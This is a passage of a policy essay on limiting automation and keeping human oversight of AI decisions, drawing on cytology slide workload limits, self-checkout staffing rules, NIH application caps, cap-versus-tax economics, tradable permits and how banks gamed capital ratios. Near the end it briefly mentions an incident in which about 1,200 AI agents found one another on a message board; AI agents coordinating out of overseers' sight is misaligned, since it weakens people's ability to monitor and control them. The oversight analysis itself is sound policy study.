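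Waymo also achieved its record with its present staffing, whatever the true ratio is. The record is good evidence against limiting the company to three vehicles per person on an ordinary day. It is little help in judging whether 70 agents would be enough in a citywide power cut, or whether the company could safely double its fleet without hiring anyone.

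## Workload limits for people who check machines

Unlike an overseer ratio, a workload limit caps how much one person may check in a day, however many machines produce the work. American laboratories that screen for cervical cancer have had such a limit for decades. Their cytotechnologists examine Pap smears (cervical cells on a glass slide) for signs of disease. Like people who review an accurate program's output, they spend most of the day looking at cases with nothing wrong.

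### A hundred slides a day

In November 1987 a newspaper exposed "Pap mills" whose screeners had an incentive to rush. Some laboratories paid by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day, according to *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010). Congress then passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) presentation, summarises the CLIA limit as a maximum of 100 slides, examined by hand, in no less than an eight-hour day.

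That works out at 4.8 minutes a slide. The limit falls in proportion to the hours worked, so someone who screens for four hours may examine at most 50 slides. The rate applies even to a single slide, so finishing one in four minutes breaks the limit. Each laboratory must also set a personal limit of no more than 100 slides for every cytotechnologist, based on performance, and reassess it every six months. One inspector told Paxton that 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists get the maximum.

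The figure of 100 came from expert opinion. Ann Moriarty, a pathologist who chaired a professional committee on the subject, told Paxton that the rule's numbers were chosen "without any scientific backing". PathologyOutlines lists daily limits of 80 slides in Canada, 70 in Australia, 25 to 50 in Italy and 32 in the UK. New York limits most screeners to 80 cervical slides, though an August 2026 proposal in the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) would apparently raise that to 100.

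### Why a slide can count as half

In 2003 the FDA approved a computerised microscope that picks out 22 small areas of each slide. The cytotechnologist passes the slide as negative if they all look normal and examines the whole slide if anything looks abnormal. The FDA allowed each cytotechnologist up to 200 slides a day with this device and, in 2008, 170 with a competitor's.

Neither limit came with instructions for counting a slide that someone had examined both in the machine's fields and in full. Federal inspectors and the profession's own inspectors counted such slides differently, so a laboratory could pass one inspection and fail the next. In 2010 the FDA settled the matter by counting a slide viewed only in the machine's fields as half, a full manual review as one, and both together as one and a half. The total may not exceed 100. These weights represent time rather than stakes, with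 values of 2.4, 4.8 and 7.2 minutes.

If a fraction f of the machine-assisted slides also get a full review, the average slide counts as 0.5(1 − f) + 1.5f = 0.5 + f. A cytotechnologist can therefore examine at most 100/(0.5 + f) slides a day.

| Slides that also get a full review | Most slides a day, weighted limit of 100 | Most slides a day, weighted limit of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 140 |
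| 10% | 167 | 117 |
| 20% | 143 | 100 |
| 30% | 125 | 88 |

The weights made the old limit of 200 stricter for anyone who looked beyond the machine's fields. A slide that raises suspicion uses up three times as much of the day's allowance as one that doesn't. Some in the field told Paxton's inspector that this penalises people for finding abnormalities. The weights are roughly fair, since a full review does take longer, but a screener who is behind schedule can catch up by judging fewer slides suspicious.

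### What happens to detection at higher speed

Studies suggest that screeners do become less suspicious. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts* cites research by Elsheikh and colleagues in which cytotechnologists cut their time from 5 minutes a slide to 3.7. The share of slides they found abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%, and false negatives rose from 3.8% to 7.0%. At 3.7 minutes a slide, a person can screen 130 slides in eight hours. If she uses the imaging device and fully reviews a fifth of them, they count as 91, so the weighted limit would allow a pace at which the false-negative rate nearly doubled.

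The American Society of Cytopathology responded with lower limits, which Elsheikh explains in CAP Today. It advises that a laboratory's cytotechnologists average no more than 70 weighted slides a day and screen for no more than seven hours, because fatigue builds up. It also recommends a full review of at least 15% of machine-assisted slides, or twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal findings if that is higher. Without this minimum, a laboratory could keep to 70 weighted slides and still examine 140 slides a day by never looking beyond the machine's fields. Elsheikh argues more broadly that faster work cancels out the extra detection the device makes possible.

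Hologic, the maker of the newest device, reports contrary evidence. *Genius Digital Diagnostics System with the Genius Cervical AI Algorithm* (2024), its instructions for a system in which AI selects cells and shows them on a screen, counts each AI-assisted review as half a slide, which allows 200 reviews a day. In Hologic's study of 12 cytologists, median review times ranged from 46 to 148 seconds a case, and the slower cytologists were no better at detecting abnormalities. But the study compared different people, so a quick expert may match a slow beginner, and either might still miss more if told to speed up.

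The FDA's review of the same study shows why one weight may not suit every laboratory. Across the four sites, teams of cytologists and pathologists caught 81.5% of high-grade precancers and cancers with the AI, compared with 74.0% by hand, but they also raised somewhat more false alarms. The site that did best by hand fell from 87.4% to 77.5% with the AI, while the weakest rose from 54.4% to 83.8%. Each site had only three teams, so these differences may be due largely to the particular people on them.

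### When the machine gets faster than the weight

The half-slide weight assumes that a machine-assisted review takes 144 seconds. Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, timed two cytologists on 1,500 smears. The cytologists averaged 133 seconds a case with the older imager, close to the assumed time, but only 65 seconds with the AI. At 65 seconds a case, a cytologist could review 55 an hour, while the prorated limit allows 25.

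The daily limit is much less restrictive. Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*, studied the same Texas laboratory after it adopted the AI. Cases per cytologist rose from 74.5 to 94.7 a day, and the laboratory needed 8.1 cytologists a day instead of 10.4. If all 94.7 cases were AI-assisted and none needed a full review, they would count as 47 slides, less than half the limit. The laboratory also found slightly more abnormalities, but Weatherhead and colleagues did not check these against biopsies, so some could be false alarms. Both papers have co-authors from Hologic.

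A regulator could update the weight to match the new speed. Since 65 seconds is 23% of 4.8 minutes, the limit would become about 440 cases a day, and few people would expect anyone to look carefully at that many. Gutierrez's subtler proposal was for the imaging system to calculate a personal weight for each cytotechnologist from their recent work. The permitted range would come from a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention study of 102 cytotechnologists. Within that range, though, someone who hurried could get a lighter weight, which would allow them to work even faster.

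Cytotechnologists must log their slides and hours every day, because compliance with the present limit depends on both. In New York they must include work at other laboratories. Inspectors check the arithmetic, and if someone has exceeded the limit, the laboratory must rescreen every slide from that day. Paxton's inspector had never seen a laboratory catch such a case itself, because managers checked that nobody exceeded 100 slides but did not divide the count by the hours.

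Moriarty nevertheless considers the limits one of the main reasons screening has improved since 1988, and far more useful than the tests of individual skill that came with them. She also warned that a maximum can become a quota. When the first device arrived, there were rumours of bosses telling staff they could not go home until they had finished 200.

### One employee for every three checkouts

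Since September 2025, Long Beach, California, has required large grocery and drug stores to assign at least one employee to every three self-checkout stations. That employee may not have other tasks that would interfere with the monitoring, according to CalChamber's *Long Beach Adopts Self-Checkout Staffing Ordinance* (2025). Stores must also keep a staffed lane open whenever self-checkout is available. LAist's *Long Beach first in nation to impose new check-out lane rules* adds that customers may take no more than 15 items through self-checkout and may not use it to buy locked goods or anything that requires identification.

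Long Beach gave theft as the reason for its rule, and Kiosk Marketplace's *Long Beach mandates staffing for self-checkout stations* (2025) cites a 16% rise in petty theft. For that purpose, the rule resembles a cap meant to help one person catch individual errors, such as unscanned goods. But the grocery workers' union campaigned for the rule, complaining that its members had too many stations to watch, and the terms mostly protect workers' bargaining power. Littler's *Checkout Checkmate* notes that managers and supervisors don't count towards the ratio. If the cashiers went on strike, managers could not legally take over the monitoring, so the store would have to close its self-checkouts or hire replacements.

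*California ordinance limits self-checkout use in Long Beach* (Retail Customer Experience, 2025) reports that Vons and Albertsons had responded within about two weeks by shutting self-checkout lanes. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a cashier serves 30 customers an hour and each self-checkout station serves 15. An employee watching six stations then serves 90 customers an hour, three times as many as a cashier, but one watching three serves only 45. The store must also pay for and maintain the machines.

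Two weeks is too short to show an effect on theft, and the closures will make any later change hard to interpret. If theft falls because the machines are gone, that won't show whether one person can watch three of them. Costa Mesa and Santa Ana, also in California, did not wait for such evidence. They brought in virtually identical rules in April and June 2026, according to Littler.

### Six grant applications a year

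The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, limits the applications that reach its reviewers rather than each reviewer's workload. In a 2025 Federal Register notice, NIH said that some investigators were submitting large numbers of applications, some possibly written with AI, and that this could unfairly strain the review process. The notice, which FR Tracker reproduces, includes evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications.

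From 25 September 2025, each investigator may submit up to six applications a year to NIH. New applications, renewals, revisions and resubmissions all count, while training and conference grants are exempt, according to Ohio State University's *NIH policy update*. NIH can easily enforce this limit without knowing who or what wrote the text, because every application names the investigator. The accompanying restriction on AI is much harder to check. Investigators at the University of California, San Francisco must certify that AI did not substantially develop their application, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*, and the university largely has to trust them.

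NIH's cap of six applications per investigator per year may do little for reviewers' workload, because it stops a few people from submitting very large numbers of applications but doesn't limit the total. NIH says that relatively few applications come from investigators who average more than six a year. If AI made applications so easy to write that 10,000 investigators each sent three instead of one, reviewers would face 20,000 more applications and nobody would have broken the rule. The policy has been in force for only about a year, so it is too early to judge.

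### Applying the three rules to AI decisions

| | Slide limit | Self-checkout ratio | NIH cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Slides, weighted by the kind of review | Stations per employee | Applications per investigator |
| Who can verify it | Inspectors, from logs of slides and hours | Anyone in the store; customers and staff can sue | NIH, from its own records |
| What followed | Better screening, by one expert's account; the maximum became the norm | Two chains closed lanes; other cities copied the rule | Too early to tell |

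The slide limit is the closest model for people who review AI decisions, because in both jobs a machine has already chosen what they look at. Suppose a full review of a claim at the invented insurer takes 18 minutes and a check of only the passages that software highlights takes nine. A reviewer with 150 hours a month could do 500 full reviews or 1,000 quick checks. Under the American weights she could do only quick checks, and she would never read the rest of a file, even when the software had highlighted the wrong passages. Requiring her to also do a full review of at least 15% of the claims would lower her maximum to about 770. Some of those claims should be chosen at random, since a reviewer who fully reviews only suspicious ones will miss whatever the software failed to flag. New York similarly requires a second person to re-examine 10% of the slides that a cytotechnologist has called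 negative.

Long Beach's ban on interfering tasks would also be worth copying. Without one, an insurer could meet a limit on claims per reviewer by counting people who spend half the day answering the phone. An inspector can see when a shop assistant is distracted, but to check office staff the regulator would need logs like those cytotechnologists keep. The regulator should also expect some firms to give up the automation instead of hiring reviewers. That would be a success if the aim is to protect jobs, but possibly a loss for customers if the software was accurate.

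A cap on output per accountable person would be the easiest to enforce, because an auditor would only have to count names. If each reviewer could sign for at most 500 claims a month, the insurer would need 200 reviewers instead of 20 for its 100,000 claims, or would have to limit signatures to the 10,000 larger ones. The count would not show whether a reviewer spent 18 minutes on each claim or signed all 500 on the last afternoon of the month, so the insurer would still need the hours log and a test of review quality.

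## Choosing between a cap and a tax

Instead of capping automation, a government could tax it and let each firm decide how much to automate. The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out when each method does better. If the regulator knows exactly what automation is worth to firms and how much harm it does, a cap and a tax can produce the same result. If the regulator is unsure, a tax fixes the cost of automating one more decision but leaves the amount of automation uncertain, and a cap does the reverse.

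### One market under both rules

Suppose a regulator sets one rule for all of a country's insurers, and their software settles q percent of claims. The insurers automate the easiest claims first, so each further percentage point is worth less to them than the last. The next point is worth (100 − q) million dollars a year, but the regulator's estimate of that value is equally likely to be $20 million too high or $20 million too low. Each further point also causes b × q million dollars of harm to customers and staff.

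When harm rises slowly (b = 0.25), the best guess is 80% automation, where the next point is worth $20 million and does $20 million of harm. The regulator can set a cap of 80% or a tax of $20 million per point. Suppose automation turns out to be worth $20 million more per point than expected. The best amount is now 96%, where the next point is worth $24 million and does $24 million of harm. The cap holds automation 16 points too low. Under the tax, insurers automate until the next point is worth $20 million to them, which takes them to 100%, four points too high.

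The gap between marginal gain and marginal harm widens by $1.25 million for every point away from the best amount. The loss is therefore the area of a triangle, ½ × 1.25 × (points of error)², which is $160 million under the cap and $10 million under the tax. The losses are the same if automation turns out to be worth less than expected. When harm rises steeply (b = 4), the cap produces the smaller loss.

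| | Harm rises slowly (b = 0.25) | Harm rises steeply (b = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | 80% | 20% |
| Tax per percentage point | $20 million | $80 million |
| Best amount if the gain is high or low | 96% or 64% | 24% or 16% |
| Amount under the tax | 100% or 60% | 40% or 0% |
| Expected loss under the cap | $160 million | $40 million |
| Expected loss under the tax | $10 million | $640 million |

In this example the tax's expected advantage is 200 × (1 − b) million dollars, so the cap does better whenever harm rises faster than the gain falls. Uncertainty about the harm affects both methods equally, so it doesn't change the comparison unless harm and gain move together. With AI they might, if a model that replaced reviewers more profitably also left fewer people able to check it. Even in the slow case, the cap would do better if harm rose by more than $7.5 million per point whenever the gain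 rose by $20 million.

The choice also depends on how much the gain from automation varies from one decision to the next. If software saves $10 on every small claim, a tax of $9 per claim lets insurers automate all of them, and a tax of $11 stops them automating any. Weitzman warns that when costs are nearly flat, the smallest error in setting a price can cause a swing like this. He compares the problem to an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft, where it would be better to order that number than to set a price for flights and hope the right number turned up.

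### Whether human capacity has a threshold

The steep case resembles the claim that people cannot regain their abilities or influence once automation passes some threshold. There is little evidence that such a threshold exists, and Kulveit and colleagues treat its location as an open research question. In the skill model by Park, Kim and Han, people gradually lose their skill if they do less than a minimum share of tasks themselves, about a quarter for school mathematics. But the loss is reversible in that model. If people take back every task, D is 0 and dH/dt = αH(1 − H), which is positive as long as any skill remains. Recovery is slow from a low level, since people with 5% of full skill improve about a fifth as fast as people with 50%. A profession whose teachers had all retired might recover less well than in the model.

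Even if there is a threshold, the case for a cap depends on how well the regulator knows where it lies. Suppose crossing it would cost $4 billion, and it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 20% and 100% automation. Each percentage point in that range then has a one-in-80 chance of crossing the threshold, so each additional point adds $50 million of expected harm. A tax of $50 million per point produces the best amount of automation whether automation is worth more or less than expected. The best cap, 50%, does $200 million worse on average.

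If crossing the threshold would cost $16 billion, the expected harm is $200 million per point, more than any point is worth. The best policy is then to stop at 20%, the last point that the regulator knows to be safe, and a cap does this exactly. Even the best tax loses $700 million on average, because no single rate stops insurers at 20% in both cases. When there is a threshold, a cap is therefore most clearly the better choice if crossing it would be disastrous and the regulator knows a safe range. Permanent disempowerment would certainly be a disaster, but nobody has established a safe range.

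Fishing also depends on leaving enough fish to breed. Jensen and Vestergaard (2003) report that Weitzman later preferred taxes to tradable fishing quotas when managers are unsure how many young fish a stock will produce. A tax can let the desired number of fish escape, but a quota does not guarantee this. A cap on the number of automated claims has the same weakness. In a month with few claims, software could settle all of them unless the law also set a minimum for human decisions.

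### Taxes on robots

Most research on robot taxes concerns wages and employment, not human control. It starts from a 1971 result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees. If a government can set a suitable tax on every good and every kind of work, it can redistribute income without making firms less efficient, so it should not tax machines used in production. The case for a robot tax therefore depends on what governments can't do with their other taxes.

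Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, assume that income tax can depend on how much people earn but not on the kind of work they do. A tax on robots can then raise the pay of workers who compete with robots, which income tax can't do directly. Assuming competitive markets and using American data on how robots affect wages, they calculate a tax of 3.78% to 6.42%. MIT News' *Should we tax robots?*, describing the published article, gives a lower range of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. Costinot and Werning also find that the best rate may fall as robots get cheaper and inequality grows, because each additional robot then has less effect on wages.

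*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2020) models an economy in which young people can choose their occupation in response to automation, but workers already in routine jobs can no longer switch. The best policy in this model taxes robots while those workers are still in the labour force and drops the tax to zero once they retire.

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) finds a stronger case for a tax, because American taxes already favour machines. It estimates effective tax rates of 25.5% to 33.5% on labour, but about 10% on software and equipment in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. Firms therefore automate some tasks that machines do barely more cheaply than people, which puts people out of work for little gain in productivity. With other taxes unchanged, the best remedy in the paper's model is a 10.15% tax on machines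 in tasks where people have the advantage. Firms would then automate only tasks where doing so cut costs by more than 10.15%, and employment would rise by 1.14%.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, this tax would be unnecessary if the government could set the other taxes at their best levels, which they estimate at about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. Employment would then rise by 4.02%. The model treats everyone as one representative household, so it leaves out inequality, which is the reason for the tax in the other two models.

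Taxes of this size would do little to limit delegation to AI. If a person does a task for €50 and AI does it for €1, a 10% tax raises the price of AI to €1.10. The tax would have to reach 4,900% before AI cost as much as the person. A 10% tax would affect only tasks where people cost slightly more than AI, which suits the aim of Acemoglu and colleagues but doesn't protect human control.

South Korea has tried something close to a robot tax. In 2018 it cut the tax credit that large firms received for investing in automation from 7% to 3%, according to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank that opposes robot taxes. ITIF cites a 2025 study by Svea Hotmann and colleagues, which found that firms then installed fewer robots. The change raised the after-credit cost of a $100,000 robot from $93,000 to $97,000, an increase of 4.3%. That is within the range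 that Costinot and Werning recommend, although South Korea was still subsidising robots.

### Taxes on tokens and AI services

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes taxing AI companies a percentage of what they bill for tokens. The government of the country where people use the AI would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would receive revenue too. Cloud companies would first test the token counts from outside, then fall back on a standard rate based on average use, and inspect the model itself only if both failed.

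Irwin and colleagues offer the tax partly as a defence against gradual disempowerment. They want governments to adopt it early, before AI income removes their incentive to look after citizens. But the tax would give governments income from AI in place of income from workers, so it would not restore the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose.

The tax also exempts most of the delegation that a cap would cover. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, so a person who chats with an AI at home would pay the tax, but a business that bought AI from another business would not. The invented insurer, for example, would pay no tax on software that settles claims. The proposal follows Korinek and Lockwood (2026), who argue that taxing tokens used in production would make the economy less efficient while people are still the main consumers.

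Removing the exemption would make little difference at a 10% tax rate. The insurer's software uses 1.9 billion tokens a month. At an invented price of $5 per million, the monthly bill is $9,500 and the tax is $950, far less than the monthly pay of one of the insurer's 20 reviewers.

Korinek and Lockwood would apply the same principle to AI revenue, taxing what consumers pay for AI services rather than the computers that provide them. They would tax computers and robots mainly at a later stage, if AI systems came to own most capital and reinvested the returns instead of paying them to people. In their model, the best yearly tax on that capital is then 1 − β, where β is how much people value spending next year relative to this year. If β is 0.96, the tax is 4%. It rises to about 11% if capital is more productive and people are less willing to shift spending over time. Korinek has an unpaid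 advisory role at Anthropic. According to *The future of tax policy*, their summary of the paper, Anthropic had no input into the analysis.

*Rethinking taxation for the age of AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also discusses taxing windfall profits and taking AI companies into public ownership. A tax on windfall profits would raise money but leave firms with much the same reasons to automate.

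### Permits that firms can trade

A regulator could also issue a fixed number of permits, each allowing one automated decision, and let firms trade them. The total stays capped, and the permits go to the firms that gain most from automation.

Suppose ten equal insurers share the market in the steep case, and each one's gain may be $20 million per point higher or lower than expected. If these surprises are independent, many cancel out, so total automation under a tax varies much less than if the gains moved together. By Weitzman's formula for several producers, the tax then does $120 million better than a fixed cap on each insurer. Tradable permits do about $180 million better than fixed caps, because insurers can trade while the total stays fixed. If every insurer's gain moves together, the tax does $600 million worse than fixed caps, and permits do no better than the caps because nobody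 has a reason to trade. The tax does better than fixed caps only if the correlation between insurers' gains is below about one in six. The correlation is probably higher than that among insurers that buy AI from the same few companies.

Tradable permits treat an automated decision as equally harmful wherever it happens. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* shows that they are never the best choice if harms in different places are independent of each other, which rules them out for some of the aims behind a cap. A cap on research compute meant to slow AI progress can allow trade, since progress depends on the total. But if the aim is for each hospital to keep doctors who can work without AI, each hospital needs its own minimum amount of practice, because extra practice at one doesn't help another.

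### A cap with a price ceiling

The regulator could keep permits from becoming extremely expensive by promising to sell extra ones to anyone at a fixed price. Under the 20% cap in the steep case, a permit for one percentage point costs $100 million if automation turns out to be more valuable than expected. If the regulator sold extra permits at $96 million, insurers would buy them until they had automated 24% of claims, which is the best amount. The expected loss would fall from $40 million to $20 million. Some loss would remain because the cap would still be too loose if automation turned out to be worth less than expected.

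A ceiling on the permit price turns the cap into a tax if it is set too low. With a ceiling of $80 million, insurers would automate 40% whenever the gain was high, and the expected loss would be $340 million. If the cap marks the limit of what is safe, a ceiling also defeats its purpose by letting firms pay to exceed that limit. And if AI keeps getting cheaper, the value of a permit keeps rising, so a ceiling that seldom matters at first may soon determine the amount of automation by itself.

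### Who would hold the permits

If the regulator gave out permits according to past use, firms that had automated early would receive the most and could sell them to firms that had kept their staff. An auction would avoid this but would give the government income from automation, with the same drawback as a token tax. A large AI company might also buy permits to keep them from its rivals, so the regulator would need to limit how many one firm could hold.

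Permits could instead go to the people automation displaces. If the insurer's reviewers held the permits, they would be paid whenever software replaced them, and they could refuse to sell during a strike. But they could sell years of permits at once and lose both advantages, which is a reason to make permits expire each month. Giving every citizen an equal number would spread the income more widely, but each person would have very little influence unless many acted together.

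However permits are first allocated, trading may move automation to the firms with the weakest oversight, because oversight costs money. Suppose two insurers each handle 100,000 claims a month and receive permits to automate 50,000 of them. Software saves each insurer $12 of reviewing time per claim. The careful insurer spends $5 per claim on checking the software, so a permit is worth $7 to it. The careless one spends $1, so a permit is worth $11. The careless insurer buys the other's permits at $9 each and automates all its claims, while the careful insurer goes back to settling claims by hand.

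AI's share of all claims is still 50%, and the insurers together gain $200,000 a month. But if poor checking costs customers an extra $6 per claim, they lose $300,000 on the 50,000 claims that moved. The careless insurer's customers also no longer have a person there to settle their claims.

The regulator could require more permits per claim from firms with weaker checks. If the careless insurer had to surrender two permits for each claim, for example, a permit would be worth only $5.50 to it, and it would sell permits instead of buying them. The regulator would have to measure the quality of oversight at each firm. If it can do that, it could also require every firm to meet a minimum standard of checking before using any permits.

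## Preventing gaming: what bank capital ratios teach

A regulator who caps automation, taxes it or issues permits for it depends on figures that firms produce about themselves. Bank regulators have depended on such figures since 1988, and economists have studied in detail how banks manipulated them.

A bank's capital is its own funds, mainly the money that shareholders put in and the profits it has kept. Suppose a bank lends $100, using $92 from depositors and $8 of capital. If borrowers fail to repay $5, the shareholders bear the loss and the depositors lose nothing. If borrowers fail to repay $10, the bank can't pay its depositors in full. A capital ratio compares this cushion with the bank's assets, after multiplying each asset by a risk weight:

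capital ratio = capital ÷ sum of (asset × risk weight)

The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), known as Basel I, set the first international minimum capital ratio at 8%. Bank supervisors from twelve rich countries agreed to it, and banks had to meet it by the end of 1992. According to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, members wanted to halt the erosion of capital standards and stop banks in lenient countries from gaining an advantage.

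| Asset worth $100 | Risk weight | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bond of a rich country's government | 0% | $0 |
| Loan to another bank for up to a year | 20% | $1.60 |
| Mortgage on a home | 50% | $4 |
| Loan to a company | 100% | $8 |
| Unused credit line to a company, longer than a year | 50% | $4 |
| Unused credit line, shorter or cancellable at any time | 0% | $0 |

Under these weights, riskier loans count for more, just as higher-stakes decisions count for more under stakes weights. The closest counterpart to the capital ratio would be the reviewers' hours divided by the stakes-weighted number of decisions that software makes.

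### Moving work off the books

The rules in the last two rows of the table let banks hold less capital while keeping much of the risk. A bank with $100 million of company loans needed $8 million of capital. It could sell the loans to a separate company that paid for them by issuing short-term debt to investors. The investors wanted assurance that someone would lend to this company if they stopped buying its debt, so the bank promised it a credit line. A line of more than a year needed $4 million of capital, but one of 364 days needed none, and the bank could renew it every year. In August 2007 many investors stopped buying the debt, and banks had to lend to these companies or take the loans back.

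The Basel Committee called it very important to cover all off-balance-sheet activity, but it exempted short and cancellable credit lines because it thought they generally carried little risk. Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026) reports that American regulators propose to count 10% of unused cancellable lines, which now count as zero. At a 100% risk weight, $1 billion of unused credit card limits would need $8 million of capital. Banks say they might have to offer less credit. The regulators reply that a bank can't be relied on to cancel its customers' credit lines in a crisis.

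An insurer could meet a cap on automation in much the same way. Suppose it sends 50,000 of its 100,000 claims to a contractor whose software settles them all, then automates half of the rest. By leaving out the contractor's claims, it can report that AI settles 50% of its claims when the true figure is 75%. The regulator can prevent this by counting each claim against the insurer whose money pays it, whoever runs the software.

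Software on standby is harder to count. The insurer might keep a program that starts only when the queue of claims passes a certain length. Like an unused credit line, it does nothing in a normal month, but after a storm it settles 200,000 claims. A regulator could count some fraction of the claims the program is authorized to settle, or make the insurer show each year that its staff could manage without it.

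### Choosing what the weights undercount

A bank can also keep everything on its books and buy assets whose risk weights are too low. Suppose a $100 company loan earns $1 a year after costs and a $100 mortgage earns $0.70. The company loan returns 12.5% on the $8 of capital it requires, but the mortgage returns 17.5% on its $4, so the bank prefers the mortgage.

Basel I gave mortgages half weight because their losses had been very low in most countries. But those losses dated from before the half weight gave banks a reason to make more mortgages. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, cite the economist Viral Acharya's argument that low weights on securities backed by home loans made them so attractive that the whole financial system came to depend on them. If he is right, the low weights helped create a risk that they did not account for.

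If the stakes weight counts only refusals, the insurer's software could offer $50 on a $5,000 claim that it would otherwise refuse. The claim would count as an approval and add nothing to AI's share. A regulator who compared the amounts paid with the amounts claimed would notice, but only after the software had done this for a while.

### When banks rate their own risk

Basel II, agreed in 2004, was meant to fix the crude weights. A large bank could estimate for itself how likely each borrower was to default within a year, and a formula turned that estimate into a risk weight. Supervisors had to approve the bank's models first. Many banks ended up with more than 100 models and thousands of parameters.

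Germany introduced the system in 2007, and Behn and colleagues used its gradual rollout to test the banks' estimates. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a large bank's own estimates determined the capital required for some of its loans but not others. Many firms borrowed from two such banks. If only one held its loan in an approved portfolio, both still estimated the same firm's chance of default in the same year, but only that bank could reduce its required capital by estimating low.

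Its estimates were 22% to 29% lower. At the median estimated default probability of 0.38%, this cut the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%. The banks charged similar or higher interest on the loans they rated as safer, which suggests that they knew the risk. By a rough calculation, using actual default rates would have raised the required capital for all loans under the new system by €34.7 billion, or 76%. An earlier version of *The limits of model-based regulation* put the shortfall in the estimates at 0.5 to 1 percentage points.

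The errors were largest where banks had most to gain, including at banks short of capital and on loans to apparently safe firms, where a small reduction in the estimate lowers required capital most. Estimates for existing customers barely changed when their loans moved to the new system, and the gap appeared mainly on loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people use it as a target. This could have happened without anyone at the banks lying, if staff gave the benefit of the doubt to models that produced low estimates.

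American evidence shows a similar pattern across banks. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) studied 14,870 large loans between 2010 and 2013, each shared among several lenders. They compared the risk estimates reported by each of 15 banks with the median estimate for the same loan. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. The difference between a low-capital and a high-capital bank reached one percentage point of default probability, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by 33%.

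Optimism does not seem to be the only reason poorly capitalised banks estimate lower risk. The link between capital and risk estimates remained after Plosser and Santos controlled for each bank's permanent habits. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained the loans' interest rates less well, which would not follow from optimism alone.

Disagreement between banks does not prove gaming, though. Federal Reserve researchers Firestone and Rezende (2013) found that nine banks' default estimates for identical loans differed substantially, but that only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, traces disagreement to differences in credit models and private information as well as to incentives. Disagreement points to gaming when the differences match what each bank gains from them.

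A bank saves capital by understating any risk, but an insurer under a cap on AI's share of weighted decisions gains only by understating the stakes of the claims it automates relative to those it leaves to people. Understating every weight equally would leave the share unchanged, because the weights appear in both the automated part and the total. With the reversibility points used earlier (1, 10 and 100 for the three sizes of claim), software that settles the small and middle claims accounts for 64% of the weighted total. If the insurer rated those claims 29% too low, the largest bias in the German estimates, the share would fall to 56%. It would have to rate them 44% too low to get under a 50% cap.

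A regulator could copy both studies by sending the same 200 claims to every insurer, asking each to rate the stakes, and checking whether the insurers closest to their cap give the lowest ratings. This is more informative than asking one firm to rate its own automation, as Anthropic does. Plosser and Santos warn that once banks know they are being compared, they may report what they expect other banks to report. It would help to mix the comparison claims with ordinary ones so that insurers can't tell which they are.

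### One good day a quarter

When a firm is judged by a number measured on a certain date, it can arrange its books to look good on that date. In 2008 Lehman Brothers, the investment bank whose collapse deepened the financial crisis, did this with a transaction nicknamed Repo 105. Shortly before the end of a quarter, it handed over securities for cash and promised to buy them back within days. This was in substance a loan, but Lehman recorded it as a sale and used the cash to pay off other debts. At the end of the second quarter, it reported about $50 billion less in assets than it otherwise would have. Lehman was trying to impress investors and rating agencies rather than meet a legal minimum, but a bank could use the same method just as well to meet one.

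The usual fix is to measure an average instead of a single day. American leverage rules use a bank's average assets over every day of the quarter, so a bank gains little by shrinking on one of them. This method requires daily records, and the average doesn't show peaks.

Some counts of AI activity have the same weakness. The number of agents running is a stock, measured at one moment, so a firm can reduce it for the day of the count. Claims settled in a month are a flow, so an insurer can't hide earlier claims by stopping on the 31st. If ten overseers have 500 agents on 89 days of a quarter and 100 on the last day, an inspector who counts on the last day finds ten agents per person, though the average is nearly 50. An average is also inadequate when the harm comes from a burst of activity. A firm that ran 1,200 agents for one week, about as many as found one another on the message board in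 the Hugging Face incident, and none for the rest of a 13-week quarter would average 92. At ten agents per person, it would need ten overseers based on the average and 120 based on the peak. A limit on agents should therefore apply to the busiest moment, which requires a continuous log.

Averaging can also make capital requirements less volatile, which is the Federal Reserve's stated aim in averaging its stress test results (Federal Reserve, 2026). Each year it estimates how much the largest American banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession, and the results help set their capital requirements. In September 2026 it voted six to one to average the results over two years, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). If a bank's test implies a buffer of 3% one year and 5% the next, it will hold 4%. This is sensible if the rise was noise,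 but if the bank really became riskier, the full increase would come a year late. The Federal Reserve will also consult the public on its scenarios and models every year, which makes the test more accountable but gives banks a better idea of what it will contain.

### A backstop and the dispute over simple rules

The main fix for bad risk weights is a second limit that doesn't use them. A leverage ratio divides capital by total assets, so a government bond counts as much as a risky loan of the same value. If a bank has $80 million of capital, the 8% risk-weighted minimum limits it to $1 billion of risk-weighted assets, and a 4% minimum leverage ratio limits it to $2 billion of total assets.

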